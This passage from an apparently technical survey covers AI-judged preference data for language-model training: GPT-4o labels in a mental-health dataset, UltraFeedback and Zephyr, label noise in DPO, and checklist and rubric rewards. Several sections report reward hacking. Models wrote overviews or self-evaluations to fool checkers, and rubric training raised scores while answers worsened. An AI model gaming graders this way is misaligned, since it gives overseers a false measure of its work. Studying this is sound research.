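The quality of online pairs depends on the reward model, though. It was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so it reproduces GPT-4o's mistakes and adds its own, and longer training against it creates more opportunity for reward hacking. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the replies' source, because online training provides more labels as well as fresher ones.

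### GPT-4o as labeller and grader

These results are open to the same objection as Muffin's pass rates, because GPT-4o both produced the training labels and graded the trained model, which could have gained by learning what GPT-4o rates highly. But GPT-4o was also the opponent, and *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on judging the psychological safety of chatbots, notes in its review of earlier work that judge models tend to favour replies from their own family. That bias would have helped GPT-4o's replies against the Llama model's. The win rates can't show which of these opposing effects was larger.

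The best answer to the objection comes from two therapists who compared the replies in 200 pairs themselves. They agreed with each other on 174 pairs (87%). One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs (92%) and the other on 170 (85%), so the label matched each therapist about as often as the therapists matched each other.

If both therapists always picked one of the two replies, then exactly one of them must have disagreed with GPT-4o's label on each of the 26 pairs where they disagreed with each other. Those pairs account for 26 of the therapists' 46 disagreements with GPT-4o, so the other 20 must come from 10 pairs where both therapists rejected the label. Both therefore supported the label on 164 pairs, and it was clearly wrong, by their standards, on only 5%.

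That is good evidence for the labels, but it covers only pairs whose scores differ by at least a point, which should be easier to judge. It also doesn't test how well GPT-4o grades replies from a model trained to match its preferences. The labels could be right 95% of the time on the original data and less often on those replies.

### Whether model judges agree with clinicians

Later studies are less favourable to model judges in this field. Li and colleagues had nine language models rate the same answers that their 100 professionals rated. The models consistently rated model-written answers higher than the professionals did and overlooked safety problems that the professionals had flagged.

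*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judge models with three clinical experts on 1,000 conversations, each with ten replies. It measured agreement using the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o is the most relevant judge here because it labelled PsyCoPref. It rated empathy 0.82 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, but ranked the models being judged on empathy in much the same order, with an ICC of 0.84. On safety, its ICC was only 0.48, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.12 to 0.86.

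If GPT-4o scores every reply 0.8 too high, the gap between the two replies in a preference pair stays the same, and so does the label. Inflated scores become a problem near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's average score for empathy was 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one.

The weak result for safety is more worrying, but it is partly due to the experts giving all nine models similar average safety scores, between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference for a judge to detect. The ICCs measure how well a judge ranks whole models after averaging over conversations. Preference training requires the judge to choose correctly between two particular replies, which is harder. The high figure for empathy therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o can choose reliably between two replies.

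High raw agreement can also be misleading. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's verdicts on whether a chatbot counsellor had caused harm matched those of two experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced between 64% and 80% agreement.

In a study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, the judge model agreed with the majority of clinicians on 70.3% of overall preferences, excluding ties, while a single clinician agreed with the majority of the others on 65.5%. The judge had chosen the trained model's reply over the untrained model's in all of these comparisons, so a rule that always picked the trained model would also have scored 70.3%, and kappa was zero. The judge's higher score is therefore not evidence that it was as good as a clinician. On safety, the judge's agreement was 71.6%,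 below the clinicians' 80.0%.

The clinicians' ratings are an uncertain standard. In the same study, their agreement on overall preference, counting ties, was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.05). Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 on eight factors. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because they held different principles. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture, so an average of their scores would not match any one psychiatrist's standard.

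PsyCoPref's therapists agreed far more often, probably because they had an easier task. They chose between two replies that differed substantially, so it didn't matter if one therapist marked more harshly than another. The psychiatrists gave absolute ratings, and their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They also rated replies to prompts about serious conditions, where the right answer depends heavily on how much risk a clinician will tolerate.

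Results are better when the judge has a narrow question to answer. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, used two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, to rate replies for soothing the user, offering another perspective, and endorsing the user's view of events or of who was to blame. On 60 replies, the judges' ratings agreed with the average of two clinically trained raters at kappas between 0.63 and 0.72. The raters agreed less well with each other on endorsement, at 0.40. An average of two people is less noisy than either person alone, so this doesn't show that the judges are better than the raters.

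In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, the best single judge reached a kappa of 0.75 and a panel of judges reached 0.74. The paper suggests that an earlier study may have found very little agreement because it used a ten-point scale and broad criteria that did not fit any particular condition. Newer models may also account for some of the improvement, since none of these studies varied the judge and the question separately. The panel's result suggests that using more judges does not replace using a good one. *aipsy-judge* goes further and argues against averaging several judges' scores when one judge makes a large error on safety, because the other scores can hide or spread that error, as they can when averaging over criteria.

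Having users rate the replies instead of a model wouldn't solve the problem. In the study by Chi and colleagues, members of the public noticed only 18 of 30 cases in which both trained raters had found that a reply endorsed the user's view. GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more when told to answer as a friend than as a therapist, but the public rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. If someone writes that their sister cancelled dinner because she despises them, a reply that accepts this explanation may feel supportive but make things worse between them. None of PsyCoPref's seven principles directly covers whether a reply endorses the user's view, so a judge could give such a reply high marks for empathy and relevance.

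All of these ratings concern what a model writes, and most concern a single reply. Therapy depends on what happens over many sessions, including whether a therapist notices that an approach isn't working. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated model-written answers above those of other therapists for clarity, respect and supportiveness, yet were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. Zhang, Eack and Chen's own model had an 87% win rate, but they still want a therapist to review its output.

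## UltraFeedback: GPT-4 ratings on four criteria

Work on general assistants had already used PsyCoPref's basic method. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected replies from a pool of models, had GPT-4 rate each reply on several criteria, and averaged the ratings. When they released the data in 2023, most open preference datasets came from human annotators and were either small or limited to one task, such as summarization.

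### Collecting the ratings

The dataset has 63,967 instructions from six public collections. They include chatbot conversations, standard language tasks, questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions with false premises. For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random to respond, from a pool of 17 ranging from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B. The pool contained several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that one family's style would appear in both good and bad replies. Otherwise, a model trained on the data might learn to recognise style instead of quality.

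GPT-4 rated the roughly 256,000 replies from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria:

- instruction-following: the reply does what the user asked and keeps to any restrictions
- truthfulness: it fits the facts and the instruction, and doesn't contradict itself
- honesty: it expresses uncertainty when the model doesn't know the answer
- helpfulness: it gives useful and correct information

A response that gives a wrong date fails on truthfulness, and it also fails on honesty if the date is stated with confidence rather than with a warning that it may be wrong.

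Cui and colleagues used four methods to make these ratings less noisy. GPT-4 gave each criterion its own score, so it did not have to weigh, for example, accuracy against format in a single number. Written standards described what each score meant. GPT-4 also saw all four replies to an instruction in one prompt, which made it less likely to score one reply more strictly than another. Finally, it had to write a rationale for each score.

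These devices don't remove every bias. One user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a short reply from Falcon, a 4 to a short reply of its own, and a 5 to longer replies from Llama 2 and UltraLM. In its rationales, GPT-4 criticized the two lower-scoring replies for leaving out details about what might affect the timing, although the user had asked only for the consensus.

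### Testing the ratings against human preferences

To test the ratings, Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM, a reward model based on Llama 2 13B. They averaged each reply's four ratings to produce 340,025 preference pairs, and mixed these with about 410,000 pairs from human-labelled datasets. A second version used an overall score from 1 to 10 instead of the average, and a third used UltraFeedback alone. The table shows the percentage of the time each version picked the reply that people had preferred, where guessing would score 50.

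| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | Summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria + human data | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Overall score + human data | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| Separate criteria only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

The last row is good evidence for AI feedback, because a reward model trained without human labels beat the best competing open model with a reported average (60.1%). Adding human data raised the average by about four points but added almost nothing on WebGPT, the only test set whose training data was not included.

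The comparison between the first two rows is harder to interpret. Separate criteria gained 1.1 points on average, about three quarters of it from WebGPT. But GPT-4 produced the overall scores by a different procedure, acting as a tutor who critiqued one reply at a time and then scored it. The first version therefore had both separate criteria and side-by-side ratings, and Cui and colleagues name both as possible explanations for the gain. Some of the overall scores also later turned out to be faulty. A fair test would have GPT-4 give each of the four replies a single overall score in the same prompt.

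Three students also judged 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with the students 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 33% of the time. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was not high.

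Reinforcement learning with UltraRM's scores also improved a chatbot, UltraLM-13B, raising its average win rate on three tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a sample of 266 comparisons, GPT-4 gave the trained model an average win rate of 67.3% and the students gave it 64.3%. These averages are close, but on one test the students' figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's, and on another it was almost 15 points lower.

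### From four scores to a preference pair

DPO needs a chosen reply and a rejected one, so the four rated replies have to be reduced to a pair. The chosen reply is usually the one with the highest average rating. The rejected reply can be the lowest-rated of the other three or one of them picked at random.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) paired the best reply with the worst and kept only pairs whose overall scores differed by at least 1.5, which left about 42,000. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) chose the rejected reply at random to increase variety and make the DPO task harder.

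Zephyr was an early demonstration that AI feedback and DPO could produce a good small chatbot without any human labels. Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face started from the pretrained model Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written, then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

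The table shows what each stage contributed. GPT-4 judged the responses in both tests. This early version of AlpacaEval reports the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench (of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated replies | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
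| SFT, then three passes of DPO (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

DPO failed without SFT because the model had not learned the conversation format and kept printing the markers that separate turns. After SFT, one pass of DPO improved the MT-Bench score by 0.36. The paper describes a large increase on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but the AlpacaEval gain was only 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score. Most of the AlpacaEval improvement came with further passes.

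Imitating the top-rated UltraFeedback replies made the model worse, so DPO's gain in this experiment did not come only from training on good replies. But those replies came from a mixture of models, so the result does not settle the later claim that imitating GPT-4 works as well as preference training.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored slightly lower than Llama 2 Chat 70B (90.6% against 92.7%). It was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4, which judges both benchmarks, tends to favour long replies and models trained on its output, which would have helped Zephyr. They trained Zephyr only for helpfulness, and it wrote a scam text message on request, with a disclaimer at the end.

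### Errors in the data

By reading examples, staff at Argilla, a data-annotation company, found that some replies had highly negative critiques but very high overall scores, usually the maximum of 10, according to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*. Argilla traced about 2,000 such cases, under 1% of the replies, but a false 10 is especially damaging because the highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen one. The Zephyr paper describes averaging the ratings, but Argilla's account implies that the released pairs used these overall scores.

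Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four ratings and picked a random lower-scoring reply as the rejected one. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the chosen reply in about 30,000 of 63,000 cases. The 2,000 known faults can explain only a small part of that. In most of these cases, the highest-scoring reply differed between the two kinds of score.

Argilla then repeated Zephyr's DPO training on the new pairs to produce Notus. Notus had a 91.4% win rate on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Changing nearly half of the chosen replies made almost no difference to these scores. Perhaps the old and new choices were usually about equally good, or perhaps the tests were too coarse to show the improvement.

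UltraFeedback also contains questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, the user natolambert reported this on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and warned that it probably inflated the scores of models trained on the data. Zephyr and Notus were affected. AllenAI and Argilla have since released cleaned versions of the dataset, which the user YodelJudo mentions in *TruthfulQA contamination*.

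Errors in individual labels are harder to count. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, checked UltraFeedback and other open datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three others, it gave the chosen reply the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. This doesn't mean that the remaining labels are all wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose that it agrees with 75% of the labels. If it never erred, 25% of the labels would be wrong. If the labels and the reward model had the same error rate $e$ and erred independently, then

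$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.75,$$

which gives an error rate of about 15%.

Some disagreements with UltraFeedback's labels reflect different values rather than mistakes. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) reports that two general reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels on 500 UltraFeedback pairs. A third scorer, which rated only safety, agreed with 45.2%, slightly less than chance. Safety is not one of UltraFeedback's four criteria, and its creators did not deliberately include conversations about it. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which reply is safer, even when they correctly identify the more helpful one.

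### What wrong labels do to a contrastive loss

A wrong label reverses the DPO update, so training makes the worse reply more probable relative to the better one. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average update at the start of training is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as strong as with perfect labels. It is 60% as strong when 20% of the labels are wrong, and 20% as strong when 40% are wrong.

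Wrong labels do more harm as the model improves, because DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the truly better reply. A correctly labelled pair has weight $\sigma(-m)$ and a wrongly labelled one has weight $\sigma(m)$. At a margin of 2, these weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the correct pairs contribute $0.8\times0.12\approx0.10$ and the wrong ones $0.2\times0.88\approx0.18$, so training reduces the margin.

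If all pairs had the same margin, the two sides would balance at

$$m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 1.39 for 20% wrong labels. The model would then still rank the replies correctly, but with less confidence. Muffin's hinge loss would settle at its small target margin under the same assumptions, since correct pairs stop pushing at that point and wrong ones don't.

Real models can also memorise individual pairs, including those with wrong labels. Zephyr reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one pass of DPO, so it must have learned any wrong labels they contained. Its benchmark scores still continued to improve, so memorising errors does not always cause visible harm. However, more passes of DPO did lower the scores when the model had first gone through more than one pass of SFT.

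Mistakes on easy pairs distort training most. Shen and colleagues express this as a ratio between the probability of a label in the noisy data and its probability in clean data. Suppose that people would prefer the worse reply only 2% of the time, but the judge reverses 20% of labels. The wrong label then appears with probability

$$0.98\times0.2+0.02\times0.8=0.212,$$

so it counts more than ten times as much as it should. If people were evenly split, the same error rate would leave the proportions unchanged.

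Their remedy avoids most of the judging by having a model write one reply and then deliberately improve or worsen it on named criteria, so the label is known in advance. However, a deliberately worsened reply may not contain the kinds of mistakes a model makes on its own.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Other methods keep the data and change the loss. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss with the label as given and $\ell'$ the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\ell+\varepsilon\ell'$, which stops the model from becoming too certain about any pair. Robust DPO (rDPO) uses

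$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Both methods need an estimate of $\varepsilon$ and treat every token in a reply alike.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, instead adjust the weight of each token, because a bad reply can contain perfectly good phrases. Their method ranks every token in a training batch by the probability that the model gives it. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the tokens at position $t$ in the chosen and rejected replies, the weight is

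$$w_t=\gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}.$$

A rejected token that is much more probable than the chosen one suggests a wrong label, so that position gets less weight. This requires no extra reward model.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method by randomly reversing labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. The table shows win rates according to a GPT judge. The other two methods, β-DPO (a variant of DPO) and SamS (which filters the training data), also aim to limit the effect of noise.

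| Method | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| SamS | 65.9% | 65.8% | 60.1% |
| β-DPO | 66.7% | 64.3% | 60.9% |
| PORT | 68.5% | 67.6% | 65.9% |

PORT lost 2.6 points as the share of reversed labels doubled, while DPO lost 5.9. At 30% reversed labels, cDPO reached 61.8% and rDPO 62.6%. PORT's advantage did not fully hold with another starting model. On AlpacaFarm, a different dataset, PORT scored 67.6% to SamS's 64.8% with Llama 2 7B, but 53.6% to SamS's 53.8% with Qwen3-4B.

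With the chosen settings, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, PORT's weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0. Every token therefore counts for more than it does in ordinary DPO, and the whole margin grows as if $\beta$ were larger. Some of PORT's improvement may come from this larger margin rather than from weighting some tokens more than others. The rule also gives less weight to positions where the model disagrees with the label, even though some of those labels are correct and are the ones the model could learn the most from.

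Random reversals are also easier to handle than a consistent bias in the judge. Zhu and colleagues tested a second kind of noise, in which close pairs were more likely to be reversed. At the 40% noise level, PORT's win rate was 62.5% and DPO's was 53.5%. But if GPT-4 consistently prefers longer replies, its labels will agree with one another, and these losses use no independent evidence that could show the preference is wrong.

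### Datasets and judges in current use

Most leading developers do not publish their preference pairs, so open datasets show only part of current practice. UltraFeedback is still one of the most widely used, and researchers who write a separate checklist for each instruction compare their methods with ratings like UltraFeedback's. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with four other open datasets by training two models that had already gone through the same SFT. The table gives average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, mathematics and code. In the table, ORPO is the name of a dataset, not the loss of the same name.

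| DPO data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

UltraFeedback improved both models, but TuluDPO improved them more. The effect also varied with the starting model. On an instruction-following test, UltraFeedback raised Qwen's score from 68.06 to 75.74 but lowered Llama's from 72.45 to 71.59. The tests in this comparison mostly have fixed correct answers, so they are weak measures of tone or how well a reply suits the user.

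Developers increasingly combine and filter such datasets instead of using a single one in full. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from all five, keeping pairs with well-written instructions and a preference order that matched the reward model's scores. UltraMix was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on the main benchmarks. Filtering by instruction quality alone or by reward alone was not enough.

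Open models have also replaced GPT-4 as the judge in some work. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the type, difficulty and quality of each instruction, and a smaller reward model based on Llama 3 8B to score the replies. Argilla's software applies UltraFeedback's criteria with any judge model, and its example uses Llama 3.1 70B. Developers can inspect an open judge and run it on their own machines, but they still have to check its ratings against those of the people who will use their model.

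## Checklists written for each instruction

UltraFeedback uses the same four criteria for every reply, whether the user asked for a poem or a translation. One criterion is instruction-following, but the judge must work out for itself what the user asked for and how much each part matters. Some newer methods list the requirements of each request, in what researchers call a checklist or rubric, before judging any replies. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. Half of the ten criteria cover details of the request, such as whether the reply lists exactly five artifacts, and the rest cover general qualities such as clear organisation.

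Narrow questions are usually easier to answer than "How good is this reply?" A program can answer some of them, and the answers show where a reply went wrong. Criteria written for each prompt also seem to train models better. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model with a separate rubric for each prompt and another with a single list of generic criteria, such as whether the reply was concise. The model trained with the generic list did worse, which they attribute to the list missing what each prompt required. But with thousands of requests, a language model has to write the checklists, and it can leave out the most important requirement.

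### Drafting a checklist from failed replies

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which, despite its name, trains with DPO on offline pairs. Four small Qwen2.5 models wrote replies of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways a reply could fail, and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100.

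A simpler approach is to have the large model write the questions directly from the instruction, but they may only repeat the instruction's wording. On 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the checklists based on sample replies in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%. On a larger set, GPT-4o also chose the checklists based on sample replies more often, by 51% to 41%. The researchers judged these checklists more comprehensive too, but GPT-4o rated the direct ones higher on that measure.

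Training with direct checklists lowered all four of the model's scores on IFEval, a test of constraints such as length and format, while training with checklists based on sample replies raised them. The two kinds worked equally well on another test, InFoBench.

### Scoring two translations

RLCF turns a checklist into a preference pair in five steps:

1. The starting model writes two replies to the instruction.
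2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, now acting as the judge, scores each reply from 0 to 100 on each item. It does this 25 times, and the average becomes the judge's score for that item.
3. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the large model writes one. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the item's score is the average of this result and the judge's score.
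4. The reply's total is the average of its item scores $s_i$, weighted by importance $w_i$:
$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$
5. The 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item go into DPO, with the higher-scoring reply as the chosen one.

In one case, a user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish. The checklist items were whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, each with a weight of 100. The first reply was "¡Hola, ¿cómo estás?", which is correct apart from an unclosed exclamation mark. The second was a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese. Without the checklist, the judge gave both replies 100, so it could not have ranked them. With the checklist, it gave the first 95.2 and the second 0.

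The program distinguished between the replies less well, giving both 100. If it checked only whether the text was in Spanish, and the judge gave the first reply 95.2 on both items, the first reply would score 97.6 for language and 95.2 for accuracy, for a total of 96.4. The second reply would score 50 for language and 0 for accuracy, for a total of 25. The judge's score would thus correct most of the program's mistake.

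Using a checklist can also keep differences that don't matter from having much effect on the scores. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the judge with the checklist gave two good sentences about forests scores of 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork, a leading reward model, gave them 33.1 and 8.0. RLCF's filter would probably have dropped this pair, while a filter based on Skywork's scores might well have kept it.

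In early experiments, models trained on checklist scores sometimes wrote an overview of the reply instead of the reply itself. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, because an overview can mention everything on a checklist without doing what the user asked. They added the same requirement, with a weight of 100, to every checklist. The reply must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and its tone must suit the context. This requirement makes up a smaller share of the total weight on longer checklists. Its share is a third in the translation example, but 19% for a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, whose checklist had five other items.

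The researchers define a reply as acceptable only if it satisfies every checklist item, as Muffin's rule does. But they rank the replies by a weighted average, which doesn't enforce that requirement.

### Results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already follow instructions. For comparison, the table includes two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72B judge with two other prompts. One asked for ratings on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the other for 25 overall scores without a checklist.

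| Training | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Imitation of the 72B model | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback criteria | 69.1 | 80.0 | – | 52.8 | 38.7 |
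| DPO, judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, checklists (RLCF) | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The FollowBench column shows how often a reply satisfied every constraint. The column omits the UltraFeedback result because the published average doesn't match the underlying scores. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge model compares replies to general requests with GPT-4's replies.

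RLCF was the only method that improved on all five tests, although its gain on IFEval was just 0.1 points under strict scoring and 2.3 under looser scoring. Skywork did better on both general tests, especially AlpacaEval, but lost 4.5 points on IFEval's strict score and 1.9 on FollowBench. The better choice depends on whether users mostly give detailed instructions or open-ended requests. InFoBench and FollowBench probably suit RLCF because they divide instructions into separate requirements, much as a checklist does.

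The best evidence for checklists is the comparison with a judge that had no checklist but used the same model and number of scores. Adding checklists and programs raised the result by 8.0 points on InFoBench, 5.0 on FollowBench and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. Most of the FollowBench gain remained without the programs, when RLCF still scored 73.8. The improvement was largest on constraints that limit what an answer should cover, such as a request to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates. The score on these constraints rose from 60.0 to 66.4. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach the model to pay attention to the whole instruction.

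Results were weaker with the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. RLCF raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but SFT on WildChat raised it to 55.8. RLCF scored slightly higher than SFT on InFoBench (80.5 versus 79.5) and made almost no difference on Arena-Hard. Removing the programs helped this model, raising RLCF's FollowBench score to 55.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 19.4 to 23.1. The full method therefore did not work as well with a different starting model, even one from the same family.

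RLCF also takes a lot of compute. Judging took nearly four days on eight H100 GPUs, while the DPO training took about three hours. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the judging time by more than half and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

The checklist scores were unreliable on safety. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the better of two replies, they were right in 71.4% of the safety cases, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. This is probably because a checklist for a dangerous request measures whether the reply fulfilled it. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

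### Rubrics as rewards in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning can use a rubric score directly, without first turning it into a preference pair. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to one prompt and each gets a reward $R_i$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation, the reply's training signal is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

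Four replies with rubric scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 get signals of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first reply more probable and the last one less probable. Like DPO, this method compares better and worse replies, but it uses new replies at every step.

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

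| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. In the three rubric experiments, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than checking each item separately and adding up the weights, and the weights helped little in a further test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the models in the main evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect its preferences.

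He, Li and colleagues at Meta (*AdvancedIF*, 2025) used examples from human experts to train one model to write rubrics and another to check replies against them. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, by 6.7 points on a test of 1,645 difficult prompts. Experts wrote the test's prompts and rubrics, and a reply passed only if it met every criterion, a stricter standard than the weighted scores common in training. The researchers also had to add criteria against reward hacking, because models were producing long evaluations of their own replies that could fool the checker.

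### Higher scores for worse replies

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of reward hacking in online training: mistakes by the judge and omissions in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the scores.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's reward kept rising after its score from the three checkers had levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria the model had newly gained credit for. In medicine, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the reply covered only one part.

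The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. On the medical questions, the three checkers preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the replies more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or penalised unwanted content. It is easier to list what a reply should contain than every way it could go wrong. This imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy, relevance and concision, though the study didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

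*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes part of the problem to the weighted sum. As with PsyCoPref's average, high scores on other criteria can offset a serious failure. Online training can make this worse, because a reminder to stay hydrated may add as much to the score as the right decision about emergency care and is much easier for the model to learn.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on such sums. The model's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, on whether the reply made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Cutting the replies by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged, so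 length alone did not cause the drop.

Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets all of them. If $q_i$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the group's score is the product of its $q_i$, so one failure makes it zero. Each group also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. This applies Muffin's rule within each group, but strong groups can still make up for weak ones. The remedy raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the 54.1 the model scored before training.

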